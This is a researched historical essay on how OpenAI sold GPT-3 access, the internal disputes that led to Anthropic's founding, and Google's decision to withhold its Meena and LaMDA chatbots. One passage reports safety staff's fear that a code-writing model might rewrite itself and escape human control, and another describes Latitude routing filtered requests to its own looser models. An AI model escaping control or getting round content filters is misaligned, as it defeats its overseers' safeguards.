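OpenAI's instruction-following paper acknowledged a drawback of selling access, which is that keeping models within a few organisations excludes most people from the most advanced technology. There was also no agreed way to decide who should get access. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion about GPT-3, appeared eight months after OpenAI began approving customers and still listed as open questions how to allocate access and what tests could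 show that such a model was safe for a particular use.

### Objections inside the company

In its public explanation, OpenAI compared the API with publishing GPT-3. Some of the staff who objected compared it instead with building the model and not releasing it yet.

According to Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project, wanted to train the model on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Many researchers doubted that this would work, and some thought that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed Amodei. But Amodei also argued that OpenAI should not release the result immediately. In a later chapter, "Gods and Demons", Hao describes this view as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. The lead over other developers was meant to buy time to make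 the models safe.

One weakness in this plan was that OpenAI kept publishing its methods. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which Amodei co-wrote, showed any competitor how to plan a larger model and roughly how much improvement to expect.

OpenAI's safety staff thought GPT-3's skill at writing code made the API particularly dangerous, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*. They worried that a program that wrote good enough code might rewrite itself and escape human control. GPT-3 was nowhere near able to do that, so the fear makes more sense as a concern about where the work was heading. OpenAI went on to sell Codex, a model made for writing code, in 2021.

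The leadership went ahead anyway. Hao reports that some of the objectors believed Altman had decided before asking for their views. Many of her sources on this were in dispute with Altman, and some had left to build a competitor, so their account of his motives calls for more caution than their account of their own arguments. Researchers and policy staff had signed the GPT-2 announcement, but Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed the API announcement, which is consistent with a change in who was in charge of releases.

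The disagreement was also about control. According to later reporting by Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist*, Amodei had tried to minimise Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3. The Decoder summarises this reporting in *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI’s tobacco industry approach*. Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020.

### AI Dungeon

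AI Dungeon, a fantasy game made by the Utah startup Latitude, was the first serious public test of OpenAI's control over its customers. Players typed whatever they wanted their character to do, and a language model wrote what happened next. The game launched in December 2019 using GPT-2 and attracted 100,000 players that month. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, which the game adopted in July 2020, and promoted AI Dungeon as an example of what the technology could do.

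The following April, OpenAI said a new monitoring system had found players using the game to generate sexual stories about children. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Altman said that some content moderation decisions were difficult, "but not this one".

Latitude found it difficult to filter AI Dungeon. It began testing a filter on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Players complained that the filter flagged phrases like "8-year-old laptop", and were angrier still to learn that Latitude's staff would read flagged stories, including private ones about adults. One player exploited a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample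 of 188,000. Latitude and OpenAI almost certainly knew that many people used the game for sexual content.

Latitude later apologised in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It wrote that it had noticed the stories in early 2021 and raised the matter with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy and gave Latitude very little time to comply. OpenAI's account differs on who acted first, and both companies had reasons to present themselves as the responsible one. Latitude also admitted banning some players for text they hadn't written. The extra stories it had used to adapt the model contained unsafe material, and after removing them it found that OpenAI's underlying model contained such material too.

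The two companies reached a settlement in August. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes Latitude explaining that when a player's text set off OpenAI's filter, the game would pass the request to one of Latitude's own models. This kept OpenAI's service within its rules, but some of the adult material OpenAI didn't want moved to Latitude's models, under Latitude's looser policy.

The episode partly supports OpenAI's case for the API. OpenAI detected the abuse and forced Latitude to change its product, which it could not have done if Latitude had been running its own copy of GPT-3. But OpenAI took about nine months to do so. AI Dungeon was highly open-ended, a quality OpenAI had warned about, and OpenAI had exempted Latitude from the content filters it required of most customers. OpenAI also had plenty of warning. Wired found that players had been posting about children appearing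 in sexual scenes since the game's early months, when it still ran on GPT-2, although Techdirt dates the problems to the arrival of GPT-3.

### What two years of customers taught OpenAI

In March 2022 OpenAI's policy and safety staff, with Miles Brundage as first author, reviewed the experience in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. They had prepared mainly for political disinformation and influence operations, and for malware in the case of Codex. They had since stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

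The feared misuse may still have happened. The staff wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most", but they could count only what they detected. Propaganda written to look like ordinary posts is harder to spot than racist fantasies typed into a chat window. OpenAI published no figures by category and was still exploring whether to share any, though its *Best practices for deploying language models* encouraged other developers to disclose what they learned about misuse.

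OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles. After a trial with longer outputs, staff found that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. They came to think that short posts making misleading content look popular might be a bigger danger than long articles.

They also conceded that when OpenAI first worked on GPT-3, it had seen the model as "an internal research artifact" and had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. So OpenAI chose the data before it was thinking of GPT-3 as a product, and then sold the model anyway. The admission also fits Latitude's complaint about unsafe material in the underlying model.

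### How iterative deployment became the doctrine

The approach OpenAI later called iterative deployment grew out of this experience. A company releases a model to a small group, watches how they use it, fixes what it can and then lets in more people, applying the lessons to its next model. In 2020 OpenAI had given this as the reason for one product's design. By March 2022 it was describing "continuous iteration" as its general approach, with risk analysis before release, small pilots, monitoring and reviews after incidents. It had also just ended the waiting list for the API. In its *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI again described cycles of testing and adjustment, and admitted that its safeguards had limits.

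The best argument for the doctrine comes from the research on unpredictable abilities. If a model accepts any text, no team can test every use beforehand, and some problems will appear only when many people with different aims try it. It is better to discover those problems in a model that struggles to stay coherent than in one that can run a company. OpenAI's mistaken assumption about long articles is a good example. Its staff had thought hard about disinformation and still guarded against what may have been the lesser threat.

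But that lesson came from a pilot with a small number of customers. OpenAI might have learned much of the same from paid testers and a few closely watched partners, without a commercial service. Some discoveries do require many users, but a company learns from them only if someone there is paying attention. AI Dungeon's players had already made such discoveries with GPT-2 and posted them online, and OpenAI still took until April 2021 to act.

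Critics can also point out that the 2022 list of strategies covers only how to release a model and does not describe any result that would lead OpenAI to withhold one. OpenAI also earns revenue from the releases it decides on. Gradual release works for harms that start small and leave time for correction, but it protects much less against the kind the safety staff feared, where the first serious failure might be irreversible.

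Selling access to GPT-3 may also have encouraged competitors to build similar models. Ganguli and his colleagues counted nine language models of GPT-3's scale that other developers, including DeepMind, Google, Baidu and Huawei, had announced by early 2022. Most were announced in a burst that began about a year after GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper alone might have prompted many of these, so they can't all be attributed to the API. But a product with paying customers showed more convincingly than a paper could that such models could earn money.

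OpenAI's staff knew this argument well. In the March 2022 post, they quoted the Charter's concern about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". They then described how safety research had made their products more useful, but did not address whether selling GPT-3 had sped up the race.

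## The Microsoft deal of 2019 and the departures that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei's conflict with OpenAI's leaders began about a year before he argued against releasing GPT-3. They first quarreled over Microsoft's 2019 investment in the company, which Amodei thought broke a promise in OpenAI's Charter. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several senior colleagues.

### The promise to stop competing

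OpenAI's 2018 Charter warned of a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise became known as the merge-and-assist clause, though the word "merge" does not appear in the Charter.

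Suppose two labs are both about a year from AGI. Each wants six more months of testing, but neither dares to take them in case the other finishes first. If the lab slightly behind has promised to drop out and help, the leader can take the six months. But the leader has to believe the promise, so the other lab must be free to keep it even when its investors would prefer to keep competing.

The clause was vague and left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close to AGI and had the right values. A lab that wanted to keep going could always find fault with a rival's values. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so staff were supposed to try to build AGI first while being ready to stop competing.

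### The capped-profit company

Staying at the cutting edge cost more than OpenAI's donors were giving. Altman said in court in May 2026 that Musk had stopped donating $5 million a quarter after failing to get control of a proposed for-profit company, and that Altman and Brockman then raised only about $50 million from charitable donors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyer pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he could not have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence about whether he could have raised a billion or two in 2019.

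OpenAI (2019) announced its solution that March, a new company called OpenAI LP that could take investors' money but would limit their returns. If an investor puts in an amount I with a cap of m times the investment, and would have earned V without any cap, the rule is:

investor receives the smaller of V and m × I

OpenAI's first-round investors could keep up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could keep up to $1 billion. The nonprofit gets whatever is left.

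A cap that high makes no difference unless the company becomes enormously valuable. An investor whose stake grows fiftyfold keeps the whole return, and so has the same reasons as any other investor to want fast growth. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that they had come down to single digits, and the press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

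The rules about control were probably more important for safety. The nonprofit's board governed the company, and investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to the Charter came before their profits. Only a minority of board members could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with another organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. It also wrote that it was working only on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI before deciding how to earn a return.

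### Holden Karnofsky's vote

One board member, Holden Karnofsky, objected to the new structure. He ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded work on AI safety. He thought the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit, and said of approving it, "I can't do that in good faith".

This account comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation of Altman for The New Yorker, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz reported that notes from the time show Karnofsky voting against the plan. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate. The official minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI responded that several employees remember him abstaining, and supplied the minutes.

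The minutes can't settle the matter because the two sides dispute their accuracy. The notes would be stronger evidence if their author were known. Karnofsky also has a family connection to the people who later left. Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025 that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). OpenAI's lawyer asked about the marriage, presumably to suggest that the company's critics had ties to a competitor. The marriage is a reason to be cautious about Karnofsky's motives, but it doesn't show which way he voted.

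The board approved the company anyway. The dispute matters because a director said he could not approve it in good faith, and a recorded "no" vote from him might have led a regulator to look more closely at what the nonprofit was giving up.

### Microsoft's terms

On 22 July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it. OpenAI would run its models exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft would become its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman wrote in the announcement that the obvious way to cover OpenAI's costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI planned to license some of its technology instead, and eleven months later it was selling access to GPT-3.

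Microsoft (2019) described the deal as founded on "shared values of trustworthiness and empowerment". Neither company published the contract. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) gives a few more terms, which Brockman provided by email. Microsoft owned a significant minority of the for-profit company and had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, a right it had not yet used. OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's profit cap. Brockman saw no conflict with the mission, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology and would refuse if doing so went against the mission.

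Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were forming a nonprofit for the good of mankind was fooling themselves. But he was attacking the whole project and could not have known about the term that upset Amodei.

### The merger provision

Farrow and Marantz obtained more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. The notes show that Amodei had pushed to adopt the merge-and-assist clause. During negotiations over the Microsoft deal, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving that clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it.

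In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now included a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman told The New Yorker that he does not remember the confrontation, which leaves open whether Microsoft had the veto.

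Even if the deal did let Microsoft block a merger, OpenAI could still have stopped competing, shared its research or lent its staff to the leading lab. Any of these would fit the Charter's wording, so Amodei's 80% looks too high. But a merger would have been the fullest way to keep the Charter's promise, and Microsoft, with a billion dollars at stake, would have had every reason to block one. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power, and would have found it hard to help a competitor against Microsoft's wishes.

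The story's reliability is harder to judge. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) also reports that Amodei's memos exist, but it relies on the same investigation, so it adds no independent support. Amodei was a party to the quarrel and now runs OpenAI's main rival. But he took the notes before he had a rival company to promote, and inventing a claim about the text of a contract would be risky, since other people have copies. Zvi, who has criticised Altman for years, thought the investigation was mostly fair but sometimes described events in a way meant to make them look suspicious.

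OpenAI continued to cite the clause as a safeguard. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause alongside the profit cap as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. The new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 left out the promise to stop competing, as Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* noted. By then at least one former researcher, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, had called the Charter a "smoke screen" in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025).

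### Older grievances and the accusation of plotting

Amodei had other reasons to distrust the leadership. Before Microsoft invested, OpenAI's executives considered raising money from rival governments. Jack Clark, then the policy director, told The New Yorker that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to contribute for fear of being left out. Executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* reports that Amodei considered the idea close to treason and nearly resigned.

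Another grievance concerned who was in charge. According to eWeek, Altman assured Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would have no authority over him, and Amodei later learned of a private agreement that gave them more power than he had been led to expect. All three parties to the agreement confirm that it existed. Under it, Altman would resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. Farrow and Marantz described it as a secret deal Altman made in exchange for the job. Altman disputes that and says he took the job only because he was asked. Brockman calls the agreement informal and says Altman offered it, over their objections, for "purely altruistic" reasons.

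Even if Brockman is right about the motive, Amodei had reason to object, because two people who can remove the chief executive have a good deal of influence over everyone who reports to him.

Some months after the Microsoft deal, Altman called in Dario and Daniela Amodei, who worked on safety and policy. According to Dario's notes, Altman told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela "lost it" and fetched the executive, who denied saying this. A person later briefed on the meeting said that Altman then denied making the accusation, and that Daniela replied, "You just said that." Altman says this is not quite how he remembers it, and that he accused them only of "political behavior".

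In his version, Altman concedes that he accused them of something. His version also fits Keach Hagey's reporting that Dario had tried to keep Brockman away from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which a chief executive might reasonably call political. But the notes contain a more specific claim, that Altman cited a source who then contradicted him, and he does not address it. Hao's *Empire of AI* reports that the Amodeis later described his tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse" (cited in Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*).

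### Tribes

Altman knew the company was divided. In a 2019 email to staff, he called its factions "tribes", Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023. According to Intelligibberish (2026), a blog highly critical of OpenAI, Hao's book names three of them: Exploratory Research, Safety and Startup.

The Startup group wanted to turn research into products as fast as possible. It had no obvious place in the organisation OpenAI described in March 2019, when about 100 employees worked in capabilities, safety and policy. The group had a commercial reason to keep models secret, since few customers will pay for something they can download for free.

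The exploratory researchers were more interested in extending what AI could do than in building products. Their views on secrecy are harder to establish. Researchers generally like to publish, and OpenAI said in its Charter that it published most of its work but expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

The Safety group wanted to prevent catastrophes. Its most powerful members shared Amodei's preference for building large models early and releasing them slowly. They also had their own reason for secrecy, since publishing a powerful model would give away their lead.

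These positions overlapped enough for the groups to work together for a while. All of them needed expensive computers, which helps explain why even people who disliked some of the terms welcomed Microsoft's money. They could also agree to keep GPT-3's parameters private. With the API, OpenAI had to choose between the Startup group's wish for customers and the Safety group's wish to wait, and the Startup group got its way.

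### Who left

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. The announcement was friendly and did not mention Microsoft, plotting or the Charter.

Besides the Amodeis, the founders of Anthropic included Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper; Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws; Jack Clark; and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks. Counts that include the staff who followed in early 2021 come to about a dozen. Anthropic launched publicly in May 2021 with $124 million from investors and a plan to build large AI systems that people could understand and control.

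OpenAI also lost the board member who had objected to the capped-profit plan. Karnofsky gave up his seat because his wife had helped to start a competitor. He backed Helen Toner to replace him, and she was among the directors who removed Altman in November 2023. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that OpenAI discussed a merger with Anthropic during that crisis.

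The Safety group soon refilled. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao attributes this partly to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and had come to rank AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. She cites estimates that the movement's funding for AI safety exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, more than twice the average of the previous seven years. The new money and recruits went to OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But according to Hao, many of the newcomers saw Altman as an opponent because they knew how the earlier group had left.

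### Why they left

In an interview published in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said his group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that larger models would keep improving and that size alone would not give a model good values. He said they started a company together because they trusted each other.

Amodei was blunter in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* in November 2024. He says it is "false" that the group left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, although there had been many questions about exactly how to do it. He also denies that they left because they disliked commercialisation, noting that they built GPT-3 and he helped sell it. He says the issue was how to do these things cautiously and honestly, in a way that built trust, so that safety was not just "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

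Amodei thought the Microsoft deal had betrayed most of the Charter, but he stayed for about eighteen months after he found the merger provision, so the deal can't have been a sufficient reason to leave. He may still have come to distrust Altman because of it. By 2024 he also had an interest in playing the deal down, because Anthropic had taken billions from Amazon and Google and could hardly object in principle to large technology companies as investors.

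Commercialisation is the weakest of the usual explanations for the departures. Amodei's disagreement over GPT-3's release was about timing, since he wanted to delay it, and Anthropic later sold its own models. OpenAI's friendly announcement contrasted research with products, which may have encouraged people to blame commercialisation.

Safety is a better-supported explanation for the split. Hao writes that Anthropic's founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation, and Amodei put a safety clause at the top of his demands. But Altman had expressed similar fears in 2015, when he wrote that a superhuman AI might wipe out humanity while pursuing some unrelated goal. If both men said they feared the same thing, they were divided over whether Altman would act on that fear when doing so required sacrifices.

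Amodei had concluded that he would not. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," he wrote in his notes. Some who stayed had similar doubts. During the failed negotiations of 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not trust his judgments and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk's lawyer read this out at the trial. Both men kept working with Altman for years, so distrust alone did not make people leave. Altman testified that he believes he is honest.

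The remaining explanation is a struggle for control. A Wall Street Journal history of the feud, carried by To Vima, reports that the founders left over safety but also over power and credit. Nobody can cleanly separate these motives, because a researcher who distrusts the chief executive on safety will want authority over the most powerful models for that reason, and one who simply wants authority can cite the same distrust. Knowing whether the Amodeis would have stayed if given full control of research would help, but there is no record that Altman offered it.

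The explanation that fits most of the evidence is that Anthropic's founders left because they had lost confidence in Altman's promises. Amodei had asked for a specific protection and Altman had agreed, but Amodei, by his own account, then found that the contract undermined it. After that, further concessions on safety would have meant little to him, and his own company would have looked like the only reliable safeguard. But this reading rests heavily on one man's notes. If Altman's version is right, Amodei was an ambitious executive who lost an internal contest and left, though his concern about safety may still have been sincere.

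### Whether the safety faction opposed scaling

The founders of Anthropic led the work on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws, and Amodei had pushed for GPT-3's enormous training run despite other researchers' doubts. It is therefore wrong to describe them, as people often do, as a cautious group that wanted to slow down and split from an ambitious one that wanted bigger models.

Amodei traces his belief in scaling to Sutskever, who told him in about 2016 or 2017 that "the models just want to learn". His fears grew out of that belief, because someone who expects models to improve almost endlessly as they get larger has reason both to worry about them and to want to build them first.

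Some of the research that made OpenAI's products successful also began as safety work. Hao lists scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that later made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Amodei describes the last as an early attempt to deal with safety. Many people in the Safety group came to feel that OpenAI had taken their work and used it against its purpose. They had some grounds for this, but they could have foreseen that a method that makes a model do what people want would interest a company with customers.

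The common description may fit other members of the Safety group better. Anthropic's founders were the group's most senior and best-documented members, but they don't speak for everyone who was worried. Critics can also argue that it makes little practical difference whether someone builds larger models out of fear or ambition. The departures led to two companies training frontier models instead of one, and by the Charter's reasoning, another competitor makes it harder for anyone to stop and test.

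## Google's chatbots, 2020 to 2022: built early and kept inside

By January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, Google's researchers had a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. They repeatedly asked to let people outside the company use it, but executives kept refusing. The people who wanted to release a chatbot left to start their own company, as did the people at OpenAI who had argued unsuccessfully for holding GPT-3 back.

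### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project in about 2018. Some colleagues were already nervous about such programs because Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler. This account comes from a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which Fox Business carried as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

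Google named the chatbot Meena. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, described a network of 2.6 billion parameters that had learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To find out how human its conversation was, they paid people to chat with it about anything they liked and to answer two questions about each reply. Did it make sense? If so, was it specific to this conversation? Replying "That's nice" to "I love tennis" makes sense, but it would fit dozens of other conversations. The score is the average of the two results:

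SSA = (% of replies that make sense + % of replies that are specific) / 2

SSA stands for sensibleness and specificity average. The specificity question stops a dull program from scoring well. A bot that said only "I don't know" and "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35%. People made sense 97% of the time and were specific 75% of the time, for a score of 86%. Meena scored 79%, and the best existing chatbots in the comparison, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56%. Meena could improvise a joke about cows studying "bovine sciences" at Harvard and add that horses go to "Hayvard". An earlier version got stuck at the end of one conversation and explained joke after joke with the phrase "outstanding in his field".

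The researchers also compared SSA with perplexity, which is another way of writing the loss in OpenAI's scaling laws:

perplexity = e^loss

Meena's perplexity was 10.2, which means its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Across versions of the model, differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. Together with OpenAI's scaling laws, published the same month, this gave readers good reason to expect that a bigger network would converse better, though Google's researchers warned that the trend might not continue. They thanked OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever for comments on a draft, so at least one person at OpenAI knew of the result before publication.

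Meena had a filter to remove toxic replies, but the researchers did not score its safety or give testers an incentive to provoke it. A high SSA therefore did not show how Meena would respond to users like Tay's. In the blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) cited unsolved problems of safety and bias and wrote that "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". They added that Google might share the model itself in the coming months to help other researchers, but it never did.

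### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer, a long-serving Google engineer who had helped invent the Transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reported that the largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words, using slightly more computation than GPT-3 required.

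LaMDA does not send the first reply it generates. It produces several candidates and estimates, for each one, how likely human raters would be to call it safe, sensible, specific and interesting. It discards candidates that fall below a safety threshold and picks the one with the highest value of:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

A further stage of training taught LaMDA to check its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator. For example, when a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Miró, though most of his career came before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced this claim with a remark about her Japanese flower arranging and a link to a gallery's website.

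The researchers measured the largest model before and after this extra training, which is called fine-tuning:

| Replies that were | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Among replies that made claims about the outside world, "grounded" is the share that a reliable source could support. For safety, raters judged replies to provocative messages against objectives based on Google's AI Principles, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias. A reply passed if, for each objective, at least two of three raters found no violation.

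Making the model larger did little on its own for safety. Before fine-tuning, a version with 2 billion parameters scored 84.8%, only about three points below one nearly 70 times larger. After fine-tuning, the small version scored 93.8%. Google's researchers therefore knew that they could not rely on size alone to make models safe, and that a modest amount of human feedback helped a great deal.

The best version of LaMDA still gave an unsafe reply to about one in twenty provocative messages, and more than a quarter of its factual replies were unsupported. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of their testers found common problems and missed rare ones. They described the model as "not the final version of LaMDA" and as a recipe for eventually making versions fit for products. De Freitas and Shazeer had left Google by the time the paper came out in January 2022, and a note beside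 their names said they had done the work while there.

### The requests

Meena's developers wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders said no because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020.

De Freitas and Shazeer persisted, asking Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant and later to offer a public demonstration. The voice assistant had more than 500 million users a month. Fox Business reported that its team experimented with LaMDA, but that executives would not approve a public demonstration.

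In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, played two recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference. In one it answered as the dwarf planet Pluto, and in the other as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had put the conversations together only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. The audience could not try LaMDA themselves.

When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, whose software lets users chat with imitations of figures such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

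Both men declined to speak to the Journal, so most of this account comes from unnamed people who heard their arguments or knew about their efforts. There is little doubt about the broad outline, because Google confirmed that it had repeatedly barred the chatbot from wider release. In 2024 Google hired both men back in a deal that cost $2.7 billion, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

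### Who could stop a release

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military identify possible drone targets. The principles included commitments on safety and bias, and a promise to build AI only where the benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. By the end of that year, Google had set up a formal review process and completed more than 100 reviews.

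Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes how the review worked. Any employee could request a review, and a central team also looked through planned research, products and deals for risky projects. The team, which included ethicists, social scientists and lawyers, considered the possible benefits and harms, looked for earlier decisions on similar cases, and proposed changes. It could usually settle a case itself. Hard cases that affected several products went to a council of senior executives, who could order major changes or stop the project.

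Google restricted several other systems as it had Meena. The council decided not to publish Google's text-to-speech models because people might misuse them. Reviewers let a researcher publish a paper on ways to fool a program that detects faked images, but kept the model private. Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021) reported that Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions since early 2020 because it feared they would be culturally insensitive.

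A chatbot that might go into both Assistant and search seems like a case for the executive council. Google's spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had held it back for various reasons over the years. He did not say who refused each request, or whether the central team ever recommended a release that executives then blocked. DeepMind decided for itself what to publish.

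The review had no strong outside check. Google announced an external advisory council in March 2019 but had dissolved it by 4 April, according to an update to its post *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Executives who also had to think about Google's business made the final decision on hard cases. The principles were broad enough that an executive who was mainly worried about embarrassment could cite safety, and perhaps believe that safety was the reason.

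### Why executives refused

Google's official reasons for withholding its chatbots were safety and fairness, and LaMDA's test scores support them. If one in a hundred of Assistant's 500 million users had sent LaMDA a single provocative message each month, it would have given about 240,000 unsafe replies a month at the failure rate in Google's test. Many of these might have been merely rude, since the raters' scale did not separate mild offence from serious danger. But Google could not have released LaMDA through Assistant and kept the number of unsafe replies small.

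Nemade later put more weight on reputation. In October 2023 he told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that the main obstacles were public relations and the memory of Tay. "PR always top of mind for leaders," he said. This is consistent with the official grounds, because a chatbot that praises Hitler fails a safety review and also makes terrible headlines. But a company worried about headlines rather than harm may not care about errors nobody notices. Nemade is a useful witness because he was there and speaks under his own name, though he had stopped working on the chatbot by the time of the later refusals. Shazeer has given a similar explanation, that large companies weigh what they could lose from a program that might say anything against what they could gain.

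Inaccuracy was a particular problem for Google because people use its search engine to find out what is true. Tools based on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. In 2023, when Google had reason to explain why it was late to release a chatbot, Elizabeth Reid, a vice president for search, compared such models to a child who makes up a plausible answer when they don't have one. But Thoppilan and colleagues had documented the problem a year earlier. When they had LaMDA teach facts about Mount Everest, about 30% of its replies contained claims that no known source supported. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tried an experimental Google writing tool, told Fortune (2023) that this sort of AI impresses people at first and then shows in countless small ways that it has "no idea what's going on".

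Executives also had an advertising business to protect. Alphabet's revenue in 2022 was nearly $283 billion, most of it from search ads, and current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared what a public demonstration could do to that business. That sounds more like a fear that a scandal would make people trust Google less than a fear that direct answers would give them fewer reasons to click on ads, though the second fear would also have been reasonable. Google was also showing search products with LaMDA-like answers internally from early 2022, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to keep such answers out of search.

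### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

De Freitas and Shazeer thought Google was too slow to release language models, but Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, thought the whole field was building them too quickly. They made that case in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which they wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They argued that ever larger models consume a lot of energy and absorb the prejudices of the web pages they learn from. They also warned that readers mistake fluent text for understanding. "Stochastic" means random, and the title compares a language model to a parrot that strings phrases together without knowing what they mean.

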